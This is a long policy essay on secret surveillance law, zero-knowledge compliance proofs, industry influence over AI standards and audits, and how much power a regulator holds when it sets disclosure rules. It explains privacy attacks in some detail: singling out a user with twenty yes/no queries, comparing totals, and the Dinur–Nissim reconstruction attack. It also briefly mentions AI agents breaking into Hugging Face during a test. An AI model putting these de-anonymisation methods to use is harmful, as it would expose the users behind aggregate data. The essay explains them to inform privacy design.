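The USA FREEDOM Act ended the bulk collection and tried to make the court more open. When a case raises a new or important legal question, the judges must appoint an outside adviser, called an amicus curiae, unless they find it inappropriate. The government must also review important opinions and publish as much of them as it can.

The court used its advisers in at least four serious cases that it decided between September 2024 and April 2025. ODNI described one in which the court appointed an adviser and then refused the government's request because the evidence did not show probable cause.

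The advisers work under tight limits. In the review that led to the March 2025 opinion, the court appointed two lawyers, Amy Jeffress and Winston Kirby Mayo, on 21 January, and they filed their brief three weeks later. The court chose the questions they had to answer, which concerned how far surveillance of the drug trade could reach after Congress added drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence in 2024. The judge's briefing order, as the opinion describes it, did not mention the FBI's filtering tool. Advisers also have no right of their own to appeal, so a ruling for the government usually ends the dispute.

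Publication has been slower than the law intended. The government released the court's October 2018 opinion on FBI searches almost a year after the judge wrote it. In 2024 Congress set a 180-day deadline, and the government released the spring 2025 opinion on 12 September 2025, 178 days after the ruling. But it missed the 13 September 2026 deadline for the March 2026 ruling. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that two senators demanded an explanation and the names of the officials responsible.

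A second secret interpretation may matter more than the March ruling on filters. According to the Congressional Record (2026), senators heard in April that several administrations had relied on a secret reading of Section 702 that affects Americans' privacy. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) warns against confusing the two.

### In defence of the court

Critics often call the court a rubber stamp. It rejected 11 of the more than 33,900 surveillance applications it received between 1979 and 2012. Walton responded in letters to Congress in 2013. The court's staff review each application in draft and tell the government about problems, so the government often changes or withdraws a weak request before a judge has to reject it. Over three months in 2013, 24.4% of applications changed substantially because of the court's questions. Walton added that ordinary judges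 had refused only five of 13,593 criminal wiretap requests between 2008 and 2012.

The 24.4% figure is good evidence that the judges read what they sign, though it covers only one summer, when the court was under unusual scrutiny. It is also little help in judging the legal interpretations behind the applications. A judge could have corrected dozens of errors in a request for phone records and still accepted that all the records were relevant.

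The judges have often been stricter about violations than the officials in charge. In February 2025, the court rejected parts of the procedures for the new drug surveillance, partly because targets did not need any link to a foreign power and would discuss many things unrelated to drugs. It approved the programme only in April. In the March 2025 opinion, the court also refused to accept the NSA's claim that an executive order's broader definition of "foreign intelligence" made no practical difference to the agency's searches, and demanded more information.

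However, the court relied heavily on others to find the problems. The Justice Department reported the alert list in 2009 and worked out in 2025 what the filtering tool was doing, although the court had ordered further reports on the tool. If the New York Times account is right, the judge went further in 2026 by objecting to tools that the executive branch was still defending. IBTimes UK says the Justice Department was reportedly appealing and the outcome is not public.

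### Proving compliance with a secret law

In 2017, the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Sunoo Park proposed a way for the public to check that officials are obeying a law it cannot read. Like the ledger for sealed court orders that Park later helped to develop, their scheme uses a public ledger, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, which Goldwasser co-invented. But in this scheme, the body that makes the secret rule also posts a commitment to it. An agency can then prove that a hidden record, such as a surveillance order, complies with the hidden rule. Nobody can secretly replace the rule, because a new version would need a new commitment that everyone could see.

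Goldwasser and Park also wanted agencies to be able to prove that they had deleted records, and showed how the system could charge a fee for breaking a rule without revealing the details.

Some of this would have helped in the phone records case. If each approved number had needed an NSA official's signature, the agency could not have proved compliance for the 15,900 numbers on the alert list that had never met the standard. The public would also have learned from a new commitment in May 2006 that a secret rule had changed.

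The scheme would not have shown that the rule was bad. If the committed rule treated every call record as relevant, each order from 2006 to 2013 could have come with a valid proof. The proofs would have made the programme look more trustworthy while the disputed interpretation of "relevant" stayed secret.

It might not have caught the alert list either. NSA staff said they thought the rule did not apply to incoming records, so they would have had no reason to produce proofs for them. FBI staff who believed they were only filtering results would not have produced proofs for their searches. The ledger would have contained valid proofs for every search that officials recognised as a query.

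### Who else can read the rule?

The court's worst failures came from how the government interpreted ordinary words. The government interpreted "relevant" to include everything, decided that a rule about stored records didn't cover records as they arrived, and treated a filter as different from a query. In each case, officials who wanted to use the data chose the interpretation, and nobody on the other side saw it in time to object. Once outsiders saw the interpretation of "relevant", an appeals court rejected it.

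A similar thing happened under Section 702. Agron Hasbajrami, a defendant in a New York terrorism case, learned that the government had used this surveillance against him. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026), a district judge held, after hearing from his lawyers, that the FBI had needed a warrant to search for his communications, although the secret court had for years approved procedures that didn't require one. The judge still let the government use the evidence.

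Data can sometimes stay secret even when the rule is published. ODNI (2025) said that it removed facts about targets and techniques from the March 2025 opinion before releasing it, but left in the court's legal analysis. The bulk phone records were a harder case, because publishing the meaning of "relevant" would have revealed the programme, and officials feared that terrorists would then avoid American phone networks. Most disclosure rules for AI do not have this problem. For example, a regulator could publish its definition of a training run and still keep the questions in a weapons test secret.

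The FBI counted only the searches that staff had labelled as searches. An AI inspectorate could instead have secure hardware record every program that opens a company's logs, then compare that record with the list of approved queries. An unapproved filter would show up in the comparison even if its designers didn't call it a search. Someone would still have to look for unapproved accesses, and the agencies that benefit from them would be a poor choice for that job.

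Counting would not have stopped Judge Howard's order, because he approved it. Stopping it would have required an opponent who could see the secret argument and had the right to appeal. The ACLU could not argue its case until a leak. In Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum's protocols, the agencies that share control of a query could serve as the opponent if at least one of them represented the people in the data. The parties to an AI agreement could appoint such an opponent before the first check.

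## Can AI developers shape what compliance proofs attest to?

The agencies that came before the surveillance court wanted to use the data, and they also chose how to interpret the wording of the restrictions on them. AI developers have a less obvious way to influence what a compliance proof should establish, even where a legislature or regulator formally sets the rule. They know which facts about a model can be measured, they employ many of the people who can define those facts precisely, and they often have a draft ready before anyone else.

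### What a proof can state

The claim "this model scored 91% on this benchmark" is easy to prove, at least in principle. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a grading method, so the claim is about a computation, and protocols such as zkLLMPoT can prove it.

"This model is safe to deploy" has no formal statement. Someone who tried to write one might begin with

P(harm in a conversation drawn from D) ≤ δ,

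where D is the whole range of conversations people will have with the model and δ is the rate of harm they will tolerate. But nobody knows D before the model's release, people disagree about what counts as harm, and choosing δ is a political decision. A benchmark replaces D with a list of questions, the definition of harm with a grading program, and δ with a pass mark. The proof then covers only the replacements.

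Suppose a model responds harmlessly to all 1,000 dangerous prompts in a test. If the prompts were a random sample of the dangerous ones users will type, the model's true failure rate is probably below 0.3%, because a model that failed that often would have only a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). If users typed a million such prompts a day, the model could still give almost 3,000 harmful answers daily. If the prompts were not a random sample, the score would put no limit on the failure rate.

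The easiest proxy measures to prove are the ones a developer already computes, such as benchmark scores, operation counts and fingerprints of weights. A regulator who wants a working proof soon will probably choose from these, even if the developer doesn't lobby for them. If a developer has never measured how often its model discourages people from seeing a doctor, it has no number to offer, and outsiders may lack the access to measure this themselves.

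### The novelist's question

Laws can have the same problem even without cryptography. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls it the specification gap, the distance between a policy's stated goal and the disclosures it requires. The paper also describes an enforcement gap, where nobody checks that disclosures are accurate, and an impact gap, where accurate disclosures change nothing.

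Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material, but a truthful summary could say that it does without identifying her book. She needs what Shen and colleagues call membership access, which lets someone submit a document and learn whether it is in the training data. The developer could prove in zero knowledge that its summary matched the data, which would satisfy the statute without telling her whether her book was used.

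Shen and colleagues suggest closing the gap by either requiring more disclosure or inventing techniques that verify more while revealing less. A zero-knowledge proof of membership would be an example of the second approach, but someone would have to define a match. A program that compared whole files would return "no" for a copy of the novel with one corrected typo, while one that looked for any five consecutive words in common would return "yes" for almost every English novel. The developer knows best how it cleaned and divided the text, so it could give the most useful advice on the definition, but it would also benefit most from a narrow one.

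### How experts think capture works

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation towards its own interests. It need not involve bribery. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek help from experts, and that the dominant technology companies supplying that expertise "are not disinterested".

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which issues policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and nine mentioned companies' control over information. The interviews show what informed people believe about industry influence, but they cannot establish how often that influence changed a rule. Agenda-setting is especially hard to document because an issue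 that policymakers never considered leaves no deleted text in a draft.

### The committee behind the AI Act

The European Union's standards committee offers more direct evidence. The AI Act requires the remaining risk from a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, to be "acceptable", but leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A company that follows the official standards is legally presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. The European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards, and they set up a joint committee called JTC 21.

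The committee does not publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, searched LinkedIn and other public sources for *Bias baked in* (2025) and found 143 people who appeared to be members. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from academia and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

The sample is incomplete, since ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the committee at more than 300 experts. But the Commission told the campaigners that most participants came from industry. It defended this as natural for highly technical standards and said civil society was better represented than in other areas of product safety.

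A head count may understate companies' influence over the final vote. National delegations cast the votes, and a multinational can join the standards body of every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Consumer and trade union organisations receive EU funding to take part, but they cannot vote. Two of the 89 members of Britain's national AI committee came from civil society. An officer of another national committee said that at most five people wrote the standards.

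Drafting a standard often begins with an open call for contributions. According to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a company that already has an internal policy can submit it and "set the frame". The closer the finished standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change.

The committee's argument over the word "risk" shows why the starting text matters. Some participants wanted to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. It treats risk as risk to an organisation, while the AI Act covers risk to people's health, safety and rights. If a recruitment program wrongly rejected more disabled applicants but saved its owner a lot of money, a sound proof based on the ISO definition could show that the risk was within tolerance.

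In this case, the companies did not get what they wanted. The committee agreed to go through the international standard line by line and depart from it where European law required, and the Commission confirmed that the standard did not match the Act. The dispute lasted more than a year, which suited companies that preferred no European standard. The dispute also shows that a few informed objectors can change a definition if they take part in the process. After Corporate Europe Observatory complained, the EU's ombudsman opened an inquiry into the process, titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

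### A code that companies helped to write

For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the EU relied first on a Code of Practice. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the drafting. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 submissions. But the companies that make the models also attended workshops with the chairs without the other participants.

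The Commission published the final Code in July 2025. Its safety chapter tells each signatory to define measurable risk tiers for its own models and explain which level of risk it considers acceptable. The company has to justify these choices to the EU's AI Office, which can object. But if a signatory used a zero-knowledge proof to show that a model was below its highest tier, the company itself would have set the threshold. A company can also decline to sign, as Meta did, and show that it complies with the Act in another way.

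### California drops its commission

California came close to letting a public body decide what AI audits check. In June 2026, a bill called SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for auditing AI systems. Two seats were for AI businesses. The other five were for an academic, a civil society representative, a workers' representative, the state accountancy board and the attorney general.

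Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), also lists the Omidyar Network, privacy and child-safety groups, and the auditing firm Eticas as supporters. The trade association TechNet opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and cybersecurity to set standards for all of them.

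Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency, rather than a commission, will decide which auditors qualify as independent verification organisations. Each applicant must submit "the benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. The auditors the state approves will therefore choose much of what they measure.

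The agency must also convene working groups on standards and criteria. The law guarantees places for engineers from competing AI companies and for AI safety experts, but not for consumer groups or trade unions, which the agency need only consult as appropriate. Neither the bill's text nor the committee's analysis explains why legislators dropped the commission. The Chamber had objected to it, but they may have had other reasons, such as cost.

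A companion law, AB 1405, sets independence rules for auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the company in the previous 12 months. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. They must report whether the company followed the internal safety standards it wrote for itself.

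OpenAI announced its support for both laws on the day Newsom signed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian standard. Newsom has since issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which requires the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than the law did.

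SB 813 makes audits voluntary. A developer that commissions one can cite it in court if sued over harm from a model, although the audit will not settle the case. The law forbids paying auditors based on the result, but a developer may still compare auditors' methods and hire the one whose tests suit it.

### Evidence that a chip can sign

Hardware and software companies are also deciding what machines should attest to. In August 2026, OPAQUE, which sells software for running AI on confidential data, announced an open specification called TRACE (OPAQUE, 2026). A TRACE record is hardware-backed evidence of what software ran, which policies governed it, what class of data it handled and which tools an AI agent used. The founding collaborators are AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, will govern the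 standard.

A TRACE record shows only that the system enforced a policy, and the organisation running the system will normally have written that policy. TRACE could still be very useful to inspectors, because a common format would let them compare records from different suppliers, and an open specification lets critics look for mistakes.

OPAQUE's main example is OpenAI's July cybersecurity test, in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced some of its usual safeguards for the test. A TRACE record might have helped investigators work out which controls were still operating, but it could also have accurately attested that the system was enforcing the reduced policy.

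OPAQUE expects people from AI companies, cloud providers, chipmakers and business customers to develop the standard. It does not mention regulators or the people whose data the agents handle, although the process is open to outside contributions. If these groups do not take part, the record could easily omit facts they need, such as whether anyone told a user that an agent had read her file.

### Who chose the auditors in Gujarat

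In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report on a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when a company no longer chooses its own auditor. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution.

The researchers and the state regulator selected 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

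- The regulator's programme assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of readings for particulates, the dust and soot from chimneys, were above the legal limit, while the technicians found that 59% were. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the main results do not show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting plants choose their auditors and how much came from the repeat measurements or the accuracy payments.

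The legal limit on pollution stayed the same throughout the Gujarat experiment, so the experiment shows how to get auditors to report more honestly against a fixed standard, not how to choose the standard. Cryptography could prevent much of the dishonesty found there, because an auditor with a sound proof of a benchmark score cannot report a better one. An auditor who wanted to keep a client would instead have to offer an easier benchmark.

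Suppose five auditors each have their own test, and a model has an independent 30% chance of passing each one. If the developer could preview the tests and choose its auditor, it would have a 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, chance of finding at least one test the model passes. If an official assigned the auditor at random, the model's chance of passing would be 30%. Random assignment stops the developer from picking a test it knows the model will pass, but it does not stop all five auditors from choosing tests that please the industry. To prevent that, someone independent must also approve the tests, much as the law set the pollution limit in Gujarat.

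### Auditors who need to be invited back

AI evaluators describe similar pressures, though there is no evidence of false reports like those in Gujarat. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free. The investigators analysed the incident with a model from the same family as one involved in it.

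On 18 November, a panel of four experts advising Newsom suggested that California consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors, as the Gujarat programme did. The panel included Gillian Hadfield, whose idea of regulatory markets influenced the advocates of structured transparency. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the panel also wants the state, rather than companies, to set baseline standards, and wants independent testing throughout a model's development. The legislature would have to pass new laws to carry out most of these recommendations.

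### Why regulators still need the companies

If regulators exclude AI developers, as the companies' critics sometimes imply they could, someone who has never trained a large model might write a rule that engineers can satisfy without reducing any danger. Developers are often the first to know that a benchmark has leaked into the training data or that a new technique has made an old measure useless. Jake Taylor helped set up the American government's AI safety work at NIST in 2023. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026), he writes that its main mistake was keeping evaluators outside the companies, because the team had neither the money nor the access to work alongside developers.

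Some company proposals would also bind the companies that wrote them. In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing of the most powerful models, with power to block a release, similar to aircraft regulation. The company's accompanying framework would give qualified evaluators unredacted risk reports and access to its most capable models, and let them publish criticism if they protected confidential details. Both Anthropic and OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year.

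These proposals suggest that companies don't always ask for weak rules, but a company can accept a demanding test and still influence what it covers. Amodei's proposal covers cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems and automated AI research. There are good reasons to start with these serious dangers, but the list leaves out unfair treatment of job applicants and the effects of chatbots on children, so a developer could pass every required test without anyone examining either.

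Groups other than AI companies might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, among others, who could use a central regulator to protect themselves from competition. A medical association could ask for a test so strict that no chatbot could pass it, and patients would have to keep paying for appointments. Excluding AI companies from drafting would make such a test harder to challenge.

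### Seats, money and public tests

Committee seats help outsiders, as they did in the European argument over "risk", but outsiders also need time, documents and votes. One expert from a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to JTC 21's papers. The trade unions' representative called following the work a full-time job, and experts usually pay their own travel costs. Public money could cover salaries and travel fairly cheaply compared with what the companies spend.

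Evaluators need much more money because running large models is expensive. California's panel suggested funding CalCompute, a public cloud computing service, through a surcharge on the fees companies pay to auditors. This would make researchers less dependent on free access from developers. But while audits remain voluntary, the surcharge would make them more expensive and might discourage some companies from commissioning them. A levy on all large developers would avoid this problem.

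Governments could also draft the standards themselves. According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw want the European Commission to preside over standards for politically contentious digital products, using "common specifications" under EU law. Voters can hold the Commission to account more easily than a private committee, at least indirectly. But the Commission would still rely on industry for much of its technical advice, and a few officials would have more control over the definitions.

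Taylor objects to a plan from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body funded by AI companies, because it would place "the measurement inside the institutions being measured". He proposes that CAISI publish standard evaluations alongside the government's classified ones. Federal agencies could require suppliers to provide results from these public tests. NIST built a market for trustworthy encryption products in a similar way, with a validation programme that began in 1995.

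Taylor responds to the worry that companies could game a public test suite by noting that the encryption methods protecting federal systems are also public. The comparison supports publishing a suite's definitions and grading rules, but the suite's current questions would have to stay secret, as encryption keys do. Publishing the definitions would let outsiders object to how harm is defined before any company had to prove anything about it.

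The June version of SB 813 included another remedy, which the final law omits. It would have required the commission to create a process for independent experts to submit their own safety standards for evaluation. A patients' group could then have proposed a test of whether a model discourages people from seeking treatment, even if no developer had measured it. The commission could have rejected the test, but developers would no longer have been the main source of ideas about what to prove.

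## Is setting the disclosure rules a lesser power than holding the raw data?

An AI developer that helps define what a proof must show can influence an inspection without seeing anyone else's secrets. Overseers who see only answers would clearly have less power in some respects than overseers who keep the files, as advocates of structured transparency hope. But someone who can keep changing the question may eventually learn much of what the files contain, and can protect favoured companies in ways that are harder to expose.

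Suppose a regulator wants to oversee how people use a company's chatbot. It could copy the company's logs to its own servers, or leave them in place and write queries to run on secure hardware at the company.

### What the rule-setter never holds

If the regulator holds the raw conversations, a thief who breaks into its servers once can take them all, and nobody can get them back. If the regulator only has the right to ask questions, a thief who steals its credentials can only question the company's hardware. If the hardware answers one yes/no question an hour, an intruder who goes undetected for a day learns up to 24 answers, and the hardware can keep a record of them.

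Holding a copy also makes it easy to use old data for new purposes. An official with the logs could search them for a journalist's sources without telling anyone outside the office. A rule-setter would have to write a new query and get the hardware to accept it, and a public log would show the change. If the company deletes conversations after 30 days, the new query would cover only those 30 days, whereas the regulator's own copy might cover years. But a regulator that could order the company to keep everything for five years would have most of the benefits of an archive without storing one.

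Comparing the power to set disclosure rules with the power to hold raw data also assumes that the data would exist anyway. Rogaway (2015), in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, writes that cryptography "rearranges power: it configures who can do what, from what". He quotes a 2014 interview in which Dan Kaufman of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, imagined organisations collecting everyone's data in encrypted form. A court would approve the search terms, and the system would return only the number of people who matched. If there were 12, the court and the agency would each turn a key to reveal those people.

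Rogaway calls this scenario nonsense, partly because Kaufman does not make clear who would hold which key. Rogaway also thinks such talk gives surveillance agencies political cover. A rule-setter in Kaufman's scheme would have less power than an agency that could read everything, but more than an agency that had never collected the data.

### One bit at a time

Engineers measure information in bits. On average, a yes/no answer carries at most one bit, and it carries that much only if both answers are equally likely. If 1% of companies fail a routine check, each result carries

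−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits.

Nobody could steal a large model this way. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so copying it at one bit per question and one question a second would take about 500,000 years.

Identifying a person takes much less information. Suppose the chatbot has 1,048,576 users, and one of them used it to prepare a leak to the press. The regulator asks whether the leaker is among the first 524,288 accounts, then asks about half of the accounts that remain, and so on. Since 1,048,576 is 2^20, twenty answers leave a single account. Thirty-three would be enough to single out anyone alive. Banning follow-up questions would not prevent this, because the regulator could number the accounts in binary and submit twenty questions in advance, each asking whether one digit of the leaker's number is a 1.

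A rule-setter who gets only yes/no answers therefore has far less power over a developer's weights than over its users. Limiting the number of questions does little good without also limiting the length of the answers, because a single query that returned the leaker's account number would deliver all 20 bits at once.

### Totals that rebuild a database

Even a stricter rule that banned questions about individuals and allowed only totals could expose one person, because the regulator could compare two totals. Suppose the hardware reports that 212 users who joined before 1 June have discussed going on strike, and that 213 users who joined before 2 June have done so. If only one person joined on 1 June, the regulator now knows that she discussed a strike.

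Adding a little noise to each total would protect her from this trick, but in 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that it would not protect her from someone who could ask enough questions. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result with a database of n people, each with one secret yes/no fact. The attacker knows everything else about them and can ask how many people in a group have "yes" as their secret. Each answer may be wrong by up to αn, where α is the maximum error as a share of the database.

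1. The attacker asks about every possible group, which takes 2^n questions.
2. She looks for a list of guesses, one per person, that fits every answer to within αn. At least one exists, because the true list fits.
3. She accepts any list that fits. It will be wrong about at most 4αn people.

If her list were wrong about more than 4αn people, it would be wrong in the same direction about more than 2αn of them. For example, it might give "no" for a group of that size whose true answers are all "yes". She asked about exactly that group. The true total is more than 2αn and the total on her list is zero, so no answer could be within αn of both, and she would already have rejected the list. Her list is therefore wrong about at most 4αn people, so if answers are off by at most 5% of n, she recovers at least 80% of the secrets.

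For 100 people, this attack would need about 10^30 questions. Dinur and Nissim also found a practical version that uses questions about random groups, and the number needed is roughly proportional to n. A standard optimisation method then finds guesses that fit the answers. This version works if the errors are well below √n, which is 1,000 for a million users. Enough totals accurate to within 100 users in a million would therefore expose most of the users, though a regulator would probably consider such a total suitably vague.

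Larger errors do not guarantee privacy either. As Cohen and colleagues point out, a system could answer every question from a random half of the records and scale up the result. An attacker could not recover three-quarters of the secrets, but might learn everything about the people in that half.

Some of these researchers successfully attacked several versions of Diffix, a commercial system that was supposed to prevent reconstruction with less noise than the theory demands. The US Census Bureau demonstrated the danger on a larger scale in 2018, so it adopted differential privacy for data from its 2020 census. The danger depends on the questions asked, however. Histograms, which count how many people fall into each of several separate groups, can be both private and quite accurate.

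### Who controls the budget?

A disclosure rule that allows many kinds of question therefore has to limit how many the verifier asks and how accurate the answers are. Differential privacy makes it possible to track the total leakage, because the ε permitted for each question adds up. Ten questions with an ε of 0.1 each have a total of at most 1, slightly less than the coin survey. For a hundred such questions, the simple sum is 10, which guarantees almost no privacy because it would let one person's record change the probability of a result by a factor of about 22,000.

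Whoever chooses the questions decides what the public finds out, within a privacy budget that limits how much privacy users can lose and that someone else may set. Suppose the budget for one year's logs allows ten questions. If a regulator uses eight on weapons and two on fraud, it cannot also use those logs to check whether the chatbot gives worse advice to one ethnic group. Doing so would break its privacy promise to users. Two regulators with separate budgets could also combine their answers, so somebody has to track the total privacy loss across both.

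A budget does little to limit a regulator that can increase it whenever it runs out. Rogaway describes a similar problem in identity-based encryption, in which a person's email address serves as the public key. An authority has to issue the matching secret keys, so it "implicitly holds all secret keys—even ones that haven't yet been issued". Likewise, a rule-setter that can amend the rule on its own has access to answers to questions it has not yet asked. Designers can weaken the authority by splitting its master key among several parties, and they can split the power to amend a disclosure rule in the same way.

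Rogaway also objects more broadly that differential privacy treats the people querying a database as the threat and its owner as trustworthy. In his view, most of the danger comes from the owner and from those who gain wholesale access, for example by theft. Ilya Mironov, an expert on differential privacy, replied that people can add the noise before their data reaches anyone, as in the coin survey, so they don't need to trust an owner. Rogaway accepted this but predicted that most designs would still be centralised in practice, partly because authorities want to have the data. Similarly, limiting a regulator's questions doesn't stop the AI company from reading its own logs.

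### Penalties without readers

The number of bits a rule-setter receives is a poor measure of how much harm it can do. For example, a regulator could have a program suspend a user's account whenever it found a forbidden subject in her conversations. She would lose her account even though the regulator received only one bit, or none if the program reported nothing.

Suppose a program screens ten million conversations a day, wrongly flags one in 10,000, and automatically suspends the users it flags. It would suspend about 1,000 innocent users daily without anyone reading their conversations. Checking the same conversations by hand, at a minute each, would take about 21,000 people working eight-hour days. The cost of that labor used to restrain governments with large archives. Rogaway notes that it has become cheaper to monitor everyone than to work out whom to monitor, and that adding one more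 phone number to a wiretap is almost free. Automation also makes it cheaper to misuse raw data, but someone who sets the rules and can penalize users automatically doesn't need the raw data.

In this respect, a rule-setter can be more powerful than someone who has the data. An engineer at a data centre might be able to read customers' conversations and could do great harm by leaking them, but she has no authority to cut off a million people. An innocent user would also find it harder to appeal against the program. If no official has seen her messages, none can explain what she supposedly did wrong, and she may have to give up her privacy to prove her innocence.

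### Questions that nobody asks

A rule-setter can also shield someone from scrutiny by choosing what the check ignores. Suppose a regulator wants to protect a company whose largest training run used 9 × 10^25 operations. It can limit its checks to runs above 10^26, and it will then have no record of that run. If it had copied the company's records, an employee could leak them or a court could demand them, and the regulator would have to explain why it had done nothing.

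Political scientists have argued about this kind of power since the 1960s. In studies of who ran American towns, sociologists usually found a small elite, while political scientists found that many groups shared power. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, argued that looking at who won actual decisions was not enough, because powerful groups could also keep issues from coming up and so limit public debate to questions that did not threaten them. They called this "nondecision-making".

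The political theorist Steven Lukes added a third face of power, which *Relative Power*, a set of University of Utah course notes, describes as influencing a decision-maker's values. If legislators come to think AI safety means whatever the standard benchmarks measure, nobody will suggest other questions, so a developer will not have to keep them off the agenda.

These ideas are easy to abuse, since a critic can claim that any missing question proves hidden influence. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the term "nondecision" fails to separate covert control from a more general bias in how a community sees its problems. For example, a check might ignore smaller training runs because a company lobbied for the size threshold, or because officials assumed that only large runs were dangerous.

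A public register of proposed questions would help tell these apart. If a rule-setter had to record each proposal and its reasons for any refusal, outsiders could see whether it kept rejecting questions that would embarrass the same company. The register would turn many nondecisions into decisions that people could study by ordinary methods, which is roughly what Debnam thought researchers should be doing. It would not reveal questions that nobody thought to propose.

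### Power held in reserve

A rule-setter may also have power over people without requiring any new disclosures. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her at will, even if he never does. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may live comfortably for years, but has to stay in the master's favour. Similarly, a company might avoid criticising a regulator that could demand any fact from its logs.

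Someone who holds the raw data has the same kind of power, so Pettit's argument does not prove that the two are equal, but it does show that counting past answers understates what a rule-setter can do. Arguably, a very unlikely abuse hardly reduces anyone's freedom. That seems reasonable for a regulator that would need a public vote to change its question, but less so for one that needs only a signature, because a new head of the agency could suddenly make abuse more likely. Pettit does not count interference as domination if the people subject to it can properly control it.

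In the contact-tracing apps of 2020, the rule-setters held very little data. In April that year, Apple and Google announced software that would let phones exchange random codes over Bluetooth and warn people who had been near an infected person. The codes changed every 10 to 20 minutes, and the phones stored and compared them without a central database. According to *Blind-sided by privacy?* (Sharon, 2020), leading privacy experts praised the design, and one consultant called the companies "the most efficient privacy regulators in the world".

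Some governments wanted their contact-tracing apps to use a central database, to help health officials decide whom to alert. Britain's first app needed to broadcast Bluetooth signals constantly, but an iPhone app could send them only while it was open on the screen. SCL's *The NHS contact tracing app* explains that Apple and Google relaxed such limits only for apps that used their own system and had no central database. Britain's first app failed, and the government switched to the Google–Apple model. In April 2021, spiked's *How privacy activists sold our sovereignty*, an opinion piece hostile to the arrangement, reported that both companies' app stores had rejected updates to the health service's apps for breaching their privacy terms.

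Apple and Google had chosen to keep most people's contacts private. They had stopped governments from collecting contact records and had not taken the records themselves, and academics had already proposed most of the rules they imposed. But two companies had decided what elected governments could learn in an emergency. Sharon argues that their legitimate success in making digital products had given them illegitimate influence over health policy and politics, and that a debate about privacy alone would miss this influence. She also reports computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman's warning that building the function into phones' operating systems created a dormant capacity for mass surveillance, which the companies controlled.

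### Four conditions

How close a rule-setter's power comes to holding the raw data depends mainly on four conditions:

- whether one party can amend the rule or several must agree;
- whether they amend it in public or in secret;
- whether a new question covers only future activity or also stored data;
- whether the people it affects can leave.

Other limits also matter, such as the number of questions, the length of the answers and the penalties that follow. But these are terms of the disclosure rule, so a rule-setter who can freely amend the rule can remove them. The four conditions determine how hard they are to remove.

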